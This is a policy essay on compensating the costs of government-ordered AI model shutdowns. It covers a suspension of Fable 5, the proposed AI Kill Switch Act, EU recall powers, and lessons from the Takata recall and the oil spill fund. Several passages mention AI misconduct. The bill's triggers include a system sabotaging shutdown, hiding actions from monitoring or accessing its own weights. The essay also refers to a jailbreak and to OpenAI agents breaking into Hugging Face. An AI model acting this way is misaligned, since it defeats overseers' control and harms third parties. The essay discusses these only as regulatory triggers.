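There is little evidence about refunds. Tech Jacks Solutions relayed reports that people who upgraded their subscriptions between 9 and 14 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled by 20 June. It warned that this conflicted with Anthropic's standard terms, under which payments are generally non-refundable. Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* offers a partial refund within 14 days of purchase in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, but this rule is not specific to the suspension.

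When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they would have to pay for each use. This was fewer included days than Anthropic had first offered (TweakTown, *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*). After complaints, Anthropic extended the offer to 12 July (Android Authority, *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* gives the final end date as 19 July. Some subscribers then received free credits, which Anthropic said were to help with the change to paid use (*Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*). Subscribers who stayed therefore got back much of the use they had missed, but a firm that had lost two weeks of development got nothing comparable.

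Anthropic seems to have borne its own lost revenue, but the amount is not public. Its prospectus for a stock market listing cites the suspension as an example of government action that could harm the business. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters account of the prospectus, gives no figure for the loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. If the suspension had reduced revenue by 5 percent for 18 days, the loss would have been about $81 million. The true share could be much lower, since customers who moved to Opus 4.8 were still paying Anthropic.

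Judging by FutureSearch's forecasts, the order made a bad outcome worse for investors without much changing the most likely one. Its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value after listing was about $627 billion during the suspension and about $720 billion after it, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion.

The government does not appear to have published what its review cost. Staff at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic supplied engineers, evidence and a redesigned classifier. Users also bear a continuing burden, because the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8.

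### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would explicitly allow the government to order such shutdowns. Lieu's office says the bill is meant to deal with AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

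According to Anadolu Agency, the bill would cover a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The firm would also have to operate the system, offer it to outside users over the internet, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These limits spare small firms the expense of compliance, but they also exclude start-ups, the developers most likely to run out of money and leave their share of the costs unpaid. A developer that only published its weights for others to run would not be covered either.

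The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident". One trigger is unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other triggers require no damage, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, gaining access to its own weights, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. The bill mostly excludes behaviour during structured testing, so Anadolu Agency doubts that the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted much of the interest in the bill, would have activated it. A reported jailbreak like the one behind the Fable 5 order would not obviously qualify either, since the model did what a user had asked.

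An order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Officials could first require the developer to block suspicious accounts, reduce the system's computing power or disable one of its abilities, then order a full shutdown if that was not enough. The developer would carry out the order itself, preserve the weights and records, and notify affected users where possible. Officials could then inspect its premises and data to check that it had complied.

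The developer could also have to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier model. This is the bill's main protection for deployers, and it could save them a lot of money, unless the earlier model shares the fault or cannot run the products customers have built. The bill mentions part of this problem, the risk that a shutdown measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It also requires the cybersecurity agency to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of enactment.

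A developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. After that it could go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Breaking the bill's general requirements could cost a firm up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

The bill sets out fines in detail but does not appear to reimburse anyone. The developer would pay to build the shutdown controls and to carry out an order, while deployers would bear any costs the backup did not cover. The bill also does not appear to fund the agencies that would investigate and verify, or to compensate a developer if a court later cancelled the order against it.

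Other American law would give that developer little help. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but courts seldom treat a temporary safety restriction as a taking. A takings claim also generally requires that officials acted within their authority, so a firm would weaken its case for payment by arguing that they had exceeded it. The federal law that permits negligence claims against the government excludes claims about decisions that involve policy judgment, which would probably include an emergency order.

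The legislation tracker PRIA lists the bill as H.R. 9917. The bill does not appear to have left committee as of early December 2026. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Critics have focused on the power itself. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets switched off and when that is justified. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the issue of continuity for businesses that depend on a model. TechTarget adds that developers may find the controls hard to build, and advises companies to cover shutdowns in their contracts with AI suppliers whether or not the bill passes. Such contracts can divide the cost of a shutdown between a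 developer and its customers, but they can't make the government share it.

### Recall powers under the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue and, if the developer offers adequate commitments to reduce the risk, make those binding instead. Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached a broadly similar settlement, but only after the model had been off for more than two weeks.

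A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent would be just under $1 billion, assuming its annual revenue is twice its first-half revenue. A firm would have to defy an order for about 49 days to owe as much at the Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day.

National authorities deal with products built on a model. When they find that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, they can order the responsible firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. The Act calls that firm the "operator", a term that includes deployers. So an authority could order a bank to stop using its AI help desk, and the bank would have to find and pay for a replacement.

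The firm that receives an EU order pays to comply with it. EU market surveillance law, which covers AI systems, also lets member states authorise their agencies to recover from the responsible firm all the costs of dealing with a non-compliant product. The Kill Switch Act appears to have no equivalent. In the worked incident, such a rule would give the public agencies a claim to their $100 million, though A would still have too little money to pay it. The EU rule does not give deployers or third parties a claim.

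The AI Act has no compensation scheme for mistaken orders, but a firm can seek damages under the EU's general rules on official liability. It must show that an EU institution committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects the firm, and that the breach directly caused its loss. A reasonable judgment made on incomplete evidence would not normally be a sufficiently serious breach, even if the model turned out to be harmless. In practice, the developer bears the cost of an honest mistake in Europe as well.

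### The argument over compensation

Those who favour compensation argue that a developer will obey faster, and report trouble sooner, if it does not expect to be ruined for doing so. They can also argue that compensation is fair, as when Australia pays farmers for animals it orders destroyed to stop a disease, because the whole industry benefits when a few herds are destroyed. A government that has to pay will also think harder before it acts, which can prevent mistaken orders but can also delay necessary ones.

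Opponents reply that a developer with a dangerous model has no more claim to payment than a restaurant that inspectors close for a rat infestation. Payment would create moral hazard. It could also encourage delay, because a developer that expected to be paid only if the government ordered a withdrawal would do better to wait for the order than to withdraw the model voluntarily.

Anthropic's behaviour is some evidence that large firms will obey without payment. The company disagreed with the order and had reason to doubt its legal basis, but complied the same day. However, it was a rich company facing penalties and preparing to list its shares, so its compliance is little evidence of how a developer close to bankruptcy would behave.

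### Justified and mistaken orders in the worked incident

Suppose a government orders A to withdraw its model, and the order causes all $400 million of response costs. The order avoids $2 billion of further losses if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is harmless. Officials have to decide before they know whether the model is dangerous, and the order is worth its cost on average when the chance that it is dangerous is above 20 percent ($400 million divided by $2 billion).

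An agency's own threshold depends on which costs it pays and whose losses it cares about. The table shows the chance of danger above which the agency would issue the order, assuming it always pays its own $100 million in costs.

| What the government pays | Agency counts the whole $2bn | Agency counts only the public's $800m |
|---|---|---|
| Its own costs only | 5% | 12.5% |
| Everyone's costs, but only if the model proves harmless | 17% | 36% |
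| Everyone's costs in every case | 20% | 50% |

Compensation makes officials slower to act, as both sides expect. Whether it makes them too slow depends on which benefits they count. Consider a justified order, where officials put the chance of danger at 30 percent and the model is in fact dangerous. An agency that counts the whole $2 billion would issue the order under every rule in the table. An agency that counts only the public's losses would issue it if it paid just its own costs. Under either form of compensation, that agency would not issue the order, and $2 billion would be lost.

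In one case, officials put the chance of harm at 10 percent, but the model is harmless and withdrawing it would be a mistake. With no compensation to pay, the agency that counts every loss would order the withdrawal and waste $400 million. Either form of compensation would prevent the order. The agency that counts only the public's losses would not order the withdrawal even without compensation. It ignores other people's gains as well as their costs, and in this case the two errors happen to offset each other.

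Compensation therefore improves official decisions only when officials are held responsible for the whole loss they could prevent and the compensation comes out of a budget they care about. If the national treasury pays and the agency's own funding is untouched, the agency may act as though the order cost nothing.

A scheme that paid for every order that proved unnecessary would also be expensive. If officials acted each time the chance of danger was 30 percent, about seven orders in ten would prove unnecessary. Ten such orders would be worthwhile, since they would cost $4 billion in all and avoid about $6 billion of losses, but the government would owe $300 million for each of the seven unnecessary ones, or $2.1 billion. A scheme that paid only for unreasonable orders would cost far less, but it would leave blameless deployers unpaid in most false alarms.

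A's readiness to comply depends on whether it caused the danger. If the order is mistaken, A owes nobody damages and has $150 million to protect. Fines of $20 million a day would exceed its $100 million of response costs after five days, so A has good reason to comply first and contest the order later, even without compensation. Compensation would therefore have little effect on whether A complies, but it would matter to A's survival, since the order uses up two thirds of its $150 million.

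If the order is justified and the causer pays, A will lose everything it has anyway, so further fines would not deter it, but a modest payment for prompt compliance might persuade it. For example, if the government let A keep $20 million for withdrawing the model within hours, the payment would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of avoiding the $2 billion loss by at least 1 percentage point. However, other developers might learn that a firm in enough trouble gets paid to comply.

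Deployers and third parties have a stronger case for payment than A does, because they did not build the model and could not have made it safe. When the order is mistaken, the rules divide the $400 million as follows.

| Who bears the cost of a mistaken order | No compensation | Government pays A only | Government pays all private costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $100m | $0 | $0 |
| Deployers | $120m | $120m | $0 |
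| Third parties | $80m | $80m | $0 |
| Public | $100m | $200m | $400m |
| Total | $400m | $400m | $400m |

Paying only the firm that received the order would leave half the cost with organisations that had no part in the decision. But a deployer that expected full payment would have less reason to keep a backup. The government could reduce that problem by paying only the costs the deployer would have faced even with a reasonable substitute ready. Under this rule, a company in Legion's position would have to show why it could not have gone back to Opus 4.8.

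## The Takata airbag recall

Deployers depend on a developer's model much as carmakers depend on parts from outside suppliers. Airbag inflators made by one such supplier, the Japanese company Takata, led to the largest vehicle recall in US history. Their propellant, ammonium nitrate, breaks down after years of heat and humidity. The degraded propellant can burn too fast when the airbag opens, bursting the inflator and throwing metal fragments at the people in the car.

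The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts about 67 million recalled airbags in the United States, in vehicles from 19 carmakers. It has confirmed 28 deaths there and knows of at least 400 alleged injuries.

### The carmaker's duty to act first

US law makes the carmaker responsible for a recall even when the fault is in a part it bought. The carmaker must write to every registered owner within 60 days of reporting the defect, and it can't charge for the repair (NHTSA, *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*, 2026). NHTSA investigates, sets deadlines and checks progress, but doesn't carry out recalls.

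This is simple for the owner, who deals with the firm whose name is on the car and doesn't need to know who made the inflator or whether that company is solvent. It is also practical because carmakers have dealers with workshops and at least some record of who owns their cars, while Takata had neither. The carmaker can then claim its costs from the supplier under their contract, so the law decides who acts first and mostly leaves the two companies to settle how the cost is finally divided.

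Takata's customers were large, expert buyers with plenty of bargaining power, but they relied on false information. Takata admitted that it gave carmakers manipulated test data from 2000 to 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. Its executives kept withholding the true results after inflators had begun to injure and kill people. Carmakers had therefore agreed to prices and warranties for a part that was much more dangerous than the data indicated.

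### What carmakers recovered

In February 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and a federal court in Michigan ordered it to pay $1 billion. Of that, $25 million was a fine, $125 million went into a fund for people injured by the airbags who had not already settled with Takata, and $850 million was for carmakers' recall and replacement costs.

Carmakers were thus due $6.80 for every dollar set aside for injured people. Fortune (2017) reported that Kevin Dean, a lawyer for some of the victims, objected that the plea agreement contained misleading statements that could help carmakers avoid liability. Dean's clients were suing carmakers, so he had an interest in raising this objection. But a company can be the victim of its supplier's fraud and still owe its own customers compensation, and a settlement that treats it only as a victim may make it harder for those customers to win their claims.

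Takata filed for bankruptcy in Japan and the United States in June 2017. Key Safety Systems, a Chinese-owned rival, bought most of the business for about $1.6 billion in 2018, and the sale provided the money for the carmakers' fund. About $368 million of the fund was for all carmakers that had bought the inflators, according to PR Newswire's *Takata Airbags Special Master Announces $850 Million Restitution Fund Allocation Program*. The other $482 million or so was for those that Takata had defrauded. The court appointed Eric Green, a law professor, to work out a formula for dividing the fund. Legal Examiner, a legal blog, gives Toyota's share as $141.3 million and Volkswagen's as $123.7 million, but it misstates other figures in the case, so these may be unreliable.

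The $850 million fund was meant to cover only part of the cost. More than 50 manufacturers were replacing at least 100 million inflators worldwide, according to Gardner Business Media's *Takata Opens $850 Million Fund to Pay Carmakers for Airbag Woes*, so the fund provided no more than $8.50 per inflator. There appears to be no official figure for the total cost, but estimates at the time tended to start at around $10 billion, or $100 per inflator. If the total was $10 billion, the fund repaid 8.5 cents on the dollar, about half of what developer A's creditors recover in the worked incident. Carmakers may have recovered a little more through the bankruptcy itself.

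New recall costs were still arising nine years later. Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.6 million vehicles on 20 November 2026, The Business Times' *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk* reports. These vehicles' inflators contain a drying agent, which the millions in earlier recalls lacked. None had ruptured, but monitoring found early signs of decay, so the carmakers will replace them. A court had fixed the size of the fund in 2017, before anyone had measured this risk, so the fund could not grow to cover it.

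### Scarce parts and missing owners

There weren't enough replacement inflators for everyone, so NHTSA sorted the vehicles into 12 groups, mainly by age and climate. Carmakers had to have parts ready for the first group by March 2016 and for the last by September 2020. Under this schedule, a 2006 car in Florida entered the recall in May 2016 and one in Minnesota entered that December. According to *NHTSA Aims to Speed Up Takata Airbag Repairs*, carmakers also had to repair every car in the highest-risk group within two and a half years after the parts were due.

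Some carmakers fitted new copies of the same faulty inflator as a stopgap. The danger grows with age, so a new inflator was safer than an old one, but the owner had to come back for a final repair and the carmaker had to pay for both repairs. NHTSA advised owners not to disable their airbags while they waited, since an airbag under recall was still much more likely to protect them than to hurt them. But owners of certain vehicles at far higher risk were told not to drive them.

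By January 2021 carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the 67 million inflators, or 75 percent, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). The total includes inflators in cars that had been scrapped, exported or stolen. Progress since then has varied by company. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, had completed about 95 percent of its repairs by February 2026 but still had 225,000 unrepaired vehicles, according to WHMI's *Stellantis Issues 'Do Not Drive' Alert for 225,000 Older US Vehicles* (2026). That month CARFAX's *225,000 More Vehicles Receive "Do Not Drive" Warning for Takata Airbags* (2026) estimated that more than 5 million vehicles nationwide still had the defective airbags.

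Most of the difficulty was in finding the cars' owners. John Buretta, the recall's independent monitor, explains in *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2020) that recalls of older cars typically stall once about 60 percent have been repaired. Past that point, he found, registration records gave the wrong owner or address for about half of the unrepaired cars. When he started work in 2015, many carmakers were doing only what the law required. Carmakers later bought better data, made phone calls, offered cash and loan cars, sent mechanics to owners' homes and had staff knock on doors.

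A weakness of making one party pay for the whole recall is that it has little financial reason to find the last cars. Those cars cost the most to find, and a carmaker meets its basic legal duty by mailing recall letters. NHTSA reports that many manufacturers have not adopted better sources of owner data because those sources are expensive and can be unreliable. The Takata recall went further because of pressure from a regulator's order and a monitor.

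Australia used a cheaper method to get 99.9 percent of recalled cars repaired. It temporarily refused to register unrepaired ones. On 1 December 2026 Green, who is now trustee of the trust that compensates people injured by the airbags, asked American states to do the same, according to ClubAlfa's *Takata, millions of "ticking timebombs" are still on US roads*. He also asked 19 carmakers to track down later owners of older cars. His trust expects well over 100 more claims in the next five years unless they act.

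### Where the comparison with AI fails

Takata could not switch off its inflators, so the recall depended on finding the cars' owners, which was the slowest and most expensive part. A developer that hosts its model can mostly avoid this step because it can remove the model from every product at once. The problem remains for downloadable models, because nobody may have a full list of the copies.

| Task | Takata inflator | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
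|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the faulty part | The owner brings in the car | The developer cuts access | Each holder disables its copy |
| Find the users | The carmaker, from poor records | The developer and its deployers, from account records | Often nobody can find them all |
| Supply a replacement | The carmaker, free to the owner | The deployer finds one | The deployer finds one |
| Check that it works | Mostly before installation | The deployer, in its own product | The deployer, in its own product |

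AI models, however, are harder to replace than inflators. Engineers design a new inflator to do the same job in the same steering wheel. Another model may answer the same question differently, respond incorrectly to instructions that a deployer wrote for the old one, or produce output that the deployer's other software can't read. The deployer has to adjust its product and test it again. In a regulated business such as banking or medicine, it may also need new approval.

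A hypothetical bank has an AI help desk that answers 10,000 questions a day. To test a substitute, two members of staff each read 2,000 sample answers at five minutes per answer, which takes about 330 hours in total and costs $20,000 at $60 an hour. Meanwhile, other staff answer the questions by hand, which costs $30,000 a day at six minutes a question and $30 an hour. If adjusting and testing the substitute takes ten days, the bank spends $320,000, of which $300,000 goes on answering questions by hand. It would have saved most of this money by testing a substitute in advance. The daily cost of waiting also gives the bank a reason to skip some of the tests.

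The carmakers' stopgap does not transfer well to AI either. They replaced defective inflators with new ones of the same design, which bought time because the fault took years to develop. Going back to an earlier AI model, as most Fable 5 customers could, helps only if that model never had the fault.

Substitutes could also run short. If a leading model is suddenly withdrawn, its users will all turn to the same few rivals, whose computing power is limited. Without intervention, the rivals would probably serve existing customers and the highest bidders first. A regulator could borrow NHTSA's approach and give hospitals priority over shopping assistants. It would also have to decide whether some users should keep the faulty model for a while under tighter limits, as most drivers kept their airbags.

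Rivals would earn money from these substitutes, as other suppliers did from replacement inflators. In the worked incident, some of the deployers' $120 million is therefore income for B, C and D. That strengthens the case for asking rivals to contribute to the unpaid share, though serving the extra customers would also cost them money.

### What developers' contracts leave with deployers

The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 gave deployers little help with such costs. Both generally capped the developer's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and both excluded lost profits and most other indirect losses. Each company promised an indemnity, which covers certain customer losses, but mainly for claims that its service had infringed someone's intellectual property. Both companies could suspend a customer's access for security or legal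 reasons, and neither promised to pay for a substitute. Large customers can negotiate their own terms, and developers often revise the standard ones.

Suppose a deployer paid its developer $300,000 over the past year and spends $2 million responding to an incident. The cap leaves the deployer to cover at least $1.7 million. It may recover less than $300,000, because the developer can argue that staff overtime and lost sales are indirect losses. The deployer would pay to search its own records, warn and refund its customers, do the model's work by hand, and adapt and test another model. Its main saving would be the fees it no longer pays for the old model.

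There is a respectable argument for dividing response costs by contract. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that contracts are the best way for companies that do business with each other to divide foreseeable losses. A developer might offer a florist generous cover and a hospital much less, because the hospital's use is riskier. The same logic applies to response costs. A deployer that can change models in an hour needs little protection and should not have to pay for more, while one that can't could pay extra for a guaranteed substitute.

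But Hyperdimensional also accepts that consumers have little or no power to negotiate software contracts, and small businesses often have little more. It proposes that each side have an AI system negotiate for it, within limits that lawmakers could set. This would make negotiation cheaper, so more small firms would attempt it. But they would have no more suppliers to choose from, and a florist's AI agent would have little leverage over a developer. Minimum terms set by law would probably help small deployers more.

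Third parties are a harder problem because they have signed no contract. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, would give developers, intermediaries and users wide freedom to divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties. Hyperdimensional suggests that contracts could provide compensation for outsiders in exchange for shielding AI companies from ordinary lawsuits. One reader objected that this misses the central question of what a careless developer owes someone who never had a contract with it. The objection seems right, since two companies negotiating a third party's compensation have an incentive to keep it low. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in the terms on which OpenAI tested its agents.

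Weil and Arnold also argue that disclosure and independent testing help companies make better contracts, because each side knows what risk it is taking on. The Takata case supports this argument, because the carmakers had the bargaining power that small deployers lack, but it did little to protect them when Takata's data were false. Even with accurate data, no contract would have let them recover money that Takata no longer had.

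### The worked incident under a carmaker's rule

When claimants share A's last $50 million in proportion to their $300 million of claims, deployers recover $20 million of their $120 million.

Suppose the deployers' contracts cap A's liability at one year's fees, which total $12 million across all the deployers. Their claim shrinks to $12 million, so total claims fall to $192 million, and the deployers recover only about $3 million. A saves nothing, because it still pays out its last $50 million. The cap moves about $17 million from deployers to third parties and public agencies. If A were solvent, the same cap would save it $108 million.

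Takata's case suggests a third rule. US law made carmakers repair the cars of people who had never dealt with Takata, and left the carmakers to pursue Takata themselves. The equivalent rule here would make deployers pay the third parties' $80 million as well as their own costs. Deployers would then have claims of $200 million against A and would recover about $33 million.

| Who bears the cost | Claims shared in proportion | Deployers' claims capped at $12m | Deployers also pay third parties' costs |
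|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $150m | $150m | $150m |
| Deployers | $100m | $117m | $167m |
| Third parties | $67m | $59m | $0 |
| Public agencies | $83m | $74m | $83m |
| Total | $400m | $400m | $400m |

The carmaker's rule fully protects third parties as long as the deployers can pay. Most carmakers could, because they were much bigger than Takata. General Motors even handles the recall for Saturn, a brand it closed years earlier. In AI, a rich developer often supplies thousands of small firms, many of which could not survive paying for someone else's clean-up. The rule would therefore suit a bank or a large software company much better than a start-up. Each carmaker also repaired only its own cars, whereas an AI deployer might have to pay for a third party's loss that its product had nothing to do with, which would be unfair.

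It does give deployers that will have to pay for the damage a financial reason to stop using the model quickly, and each can do so without waiting for A. A still has no financial reason to withdraw the model quickly.

The Takata sentence also set up separate funds for recall costs and injury claims. In the earlier example, injured people had another $700 million in claims, and every claimant received 5 cents on the dollar. If a court divided A's $50 million in the same proportions as Takata's two restitution funds, claimants with response costs would receive about 15 cents on the dollar and injured people less than 1 cent.

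## The US oil spill fund

Carmakers paid for the Takata recall first and recovered only a small part of the cost later, because Takata had little money left. US law on oil spills also makes one firm pay first, but it backs that firm with a public fund that the oil industry has already paid into. Congress created this fund, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, in 1986 but didn't allow spending from it until it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska.

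### From the spill to the repayment

The owner or operator of the ship or installation, whom the Act calls the responsible party, must report the spill and clean it up. A Coast Guard officer takes charge on the coast, and an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officer takes charge inland. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills*, the officer decides how thorough the clean-up must be and can monitor the responsible party's work, direct it, or begin cleaning up with federal resources. If the responsible party is slow, or nobody knows who it is, the officer draws on the fund at once. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)* describes emergency money available 24 hours a day. The Coast Guard later bills the responsible party and returns whatever it collects to the fund.

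Businesses and residents follow a slower route. They must first send their claims to the responsible party. If it has not paid within 90 days, the U.S. Code lets them either sue it or claim from the fund. A state governor can claim the state's own clean-up costs directly from the fund. When the fund pays a claim, it takes over the right to sue, so a fisherman does not have to sue an oil company himself. A responsible party that blames someone else for the spill must still pay the claimants before pursuing the other party itself.

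A similar fund for AI would have helped Hugging Face. The company could have billed OpenAI in July, when OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders, and turned to the fund by late October if OpenAI hadn't paid. The fund's lawyers would then have handled any dispute with OpenAI.

### Removal costs and damages

The Act treats removal costs separately from the harm the oil does. Removal costs are the costs of containing and cleaning up a spill, or of preventing one when there is a serious threat. Governments can recover all their removal costs, but anyone else can recover only the costs of work that fits the National Contingency Plan, the federal government's standing plan for spills.

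The U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* lists six kinds of damages:

- injury to natural resources
- injury to property
- loss of the fish, game or other resources that people live on
- lost taxes, rents and other government revenue
- lost profits and earnings
- the cost of extra public services

Two kinds of claim allowed under the Act would, if extended to AI incidents, remove obstacles that victims face in an ordinary negligence claim. Anyone can claim profits lost because of damage to property or natural resources, even if they don't own what was damaged. State and local governments can also recover the cost of extra services such as fire protection, a cost that American courts usually leave to taxpayers.

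The Act's two categories do not quite match response costs and compensation. If a bank pays staff to do the work of a withdrawn model, that is a response cost, but the nearest equivalent in an oil case would be lost earnings, which count as damages. The fund can pay both, so the difference matters less.

### How much each party can owe

| Rule | Amount |
|---|---|
| Emergency money available without a vote in Congress | $50m a year, plus advances of up to $100m each |
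| Most the fund can spend on one incident | $1.5bn, of which up to $750m for natural resource damages |
| Liability limit for a large double-hulled tanker | $1,900 per gross ton or $16m, whichever is greater |
| Liability limit for an offshore platform | All removal costs, plus $75m for damages |
| Liability limit for an onshore facility | $350m |
| Levy on oil | 9 cents a barrel until 31 December 2025, and nothing since |

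The liability limits in the table come from the statute, and regulators must adjust them for significant inflation at least every three years. The $75 million limit, for example, had reached about $168 million by 2023. At the statutory rate, a double-hulled tanker of 80,000 gross tons has a limit of $152 million, which includes the owner's own clean-up spending. An owner that has paid more than its limit can ask the fund for the difference.

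Under the U.S. Code, a responsible party loses the limit on its liability if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill. It also loses the limit if it fails to report the spill, refuses reasonable help to the officials in charge, or disobeys a clean-up order without good cause. The owner of an offshore platform must repay all of the government's removal costs in any case.

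These conditions give the owner a financial reason to act quickly, but they can also lead to disputes after the fund has paid. After an incident in San Francisco Bay in April 2017, the claimants blamed an act of God, one of the Act's few complete defences, and asked the fund to repay what they had spent above their limit. The National Pollution Funds Center, the Coast Guard office that runs the fund, decided that the claimants had proved neither the defence nor a right to the limit.

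Ships must also prove in advance that they can pay, so an owner with few assets can't simply leave its debts to the fund. The U.S. Code's *Financial responsibility* section applies this rule to most vessels over 300 gross tons and tankers over 100, and requires proof, usually an insurer's guarantee, that covers the ship's maximum liability. If the owner doesn't provide it, the government withholds or revokes the ship's clearance, according to PolicyRisk's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, a copy of the same law.

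### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig started a spill of more than 100 million gallons of oil in the Gulf of Mexico. BP and the other responsible parties paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). That is about 45 times the most the fund can now spend on one incident. They paid it directly, so the spill never tested the fund's limit. BP also waived its $75 million limit on damages, and a judge later found it grossly negligent, which would have removed the limit anyway.

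The result depended on BP's wealth. If the same spill had come from a company worth $5 billion, the fund could have added up to $1.5 billion under today's limit, and everyone else would have recovered about 10 cents on the dollar.

The spill did expose a weakness in the emergency money. At the time the Coast Guard could take only one advance of up to $100 million on top of its $50 million a year. Congress passed a special law on 15 June 2010, eight weeks after the explosion, to allow repeated advances for this spill. It extended that rule to all spills in 2022, the U.S. Code records, with a duty to notify Congress within 30 days of each advance. (The Congressional Research Service still gave the old ceiling of $150 million a year in 2025.)

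### A levy that keeps lapsing

Refineries and importers pay most of the oil levy. Congress has let it lapse from the end of 1994 until 2006, for all of 2019, and again at the end of 2025. The IRS notice *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirms the latest lapse. In June 2026, The Tax Adviser still described the levy as expired, and Congress does not appear to have renewed it since.

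The fund can operate without the levy for some time. It held $9.6 billion in September 2024, enough to pay the maximum for six incidents, and earned $362 million in interest that year, more than its recent annual spending. An opinion article in Common Dreams called the lapse a tax break for the oil industry that leaves the country exposed to major spills. The warning about exposure seems premature with a balance this large, but the fund has run low before. In the 2006 fiscal year, after more than a decade without the levy, its balance fell to $485 million, less than half of what it could then spend on a single spill.

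An earlier version of the levy partly solved this problem. It stopped in 1993 when the fund reached its ceiling and restarted a year later when the balance fell below $1 billion. An expiry date in the law then ended the levy, and Congress later repealed the rule that suspended collection when the fund reached a ceiling. A levy that started and stopped automatically based on the fund's balance, with no expiry date, would avoid both idle money and the need for a new vote each time the fund ran down.

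The fund gets little of its income from polluters' repayments. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions* puts recoveries at about $7 million to $14 million a year. In nearly half of spills, officials cannot identify the source or a responsible party. The fund generally can't recover costs above a liability limit either, and many leaking onshore sites are abandoned or uninsured. These recoveries exclude what responsible parties pay directly, which in a large spill can be almost the whole cost, so the low figure shows how hard it is to collect from firms that didn't pay at the start.

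### Superfund and its missing taxes

Superfund, which Congress created in 1980 for toxic waste sites, also combines liability with industry taxes. Under both laws the government can demand the whole cost from any one responsible party without proving carelessness; PolicyRisk describes oil spill liability in the same terms. Holding one party liable for the whole cost causes less trouble after a tanker spill, which usually has one source, than at a landfill, which may have had hundreds of users over several decades.

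Suppose a dump costs $50 million to clean up. A paint maker left 5 percent of the waste, other surviving firms left 35 percent, and firms that have since closed left the remaining 60 percent. The government can demand all $50 million from the paint maker, which can then sue the other survivors for contributions. If the court divides the closed firms' share among the survivors in proportion to their waste, the paint maker ends up paying $6.25 million, two and a half times its own share, plus legal fees. Establishing who dumped what can take years, and every firm has an incentive to dispute the figures.

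Superfund's taxes on oil and chemicals expired at the end of 1995, and ordinary taxpayers gradually took over the cost of sites where no responsible party could pay. *Lankford backs bill that would cut oil tax for Superfund cleanup* (Bennett-Steele, 2026) cites a government audit showing that the programme's funding declined from the 1999 fiscal year, which limited what the EPA could do. The number of non-federal sites where the agency finished construction work was more than four fifths lower in 2013 than in 1999. The lapsed taxes can't explain all of that decline, because the remaining sites were often larger and more complicated. Work at Tar Creek, a former mining area in Oklahoma, began in the 1980s, and 30 million tons of waste are still there.

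The chemical tax returned in July 2022 and the petroleum tax in 2023. *Hoeven, Barrasso Introduce the Pay Less at the Pump Act* (Office of Senator John Hoeven, 2026) criticizes the petroleum tax for returning at 16.4 cents a barrel instead of the original 9.7. The rate has since risen with inflation to 18 cents. In February 2026, Hoeven and his allies introduced a bill to repeal the tax, arguing that it raises prices for families. Superfund is more vulnerable than the oil spill fund to losing a tax, because its clean-ups last for decades and need new money every year.

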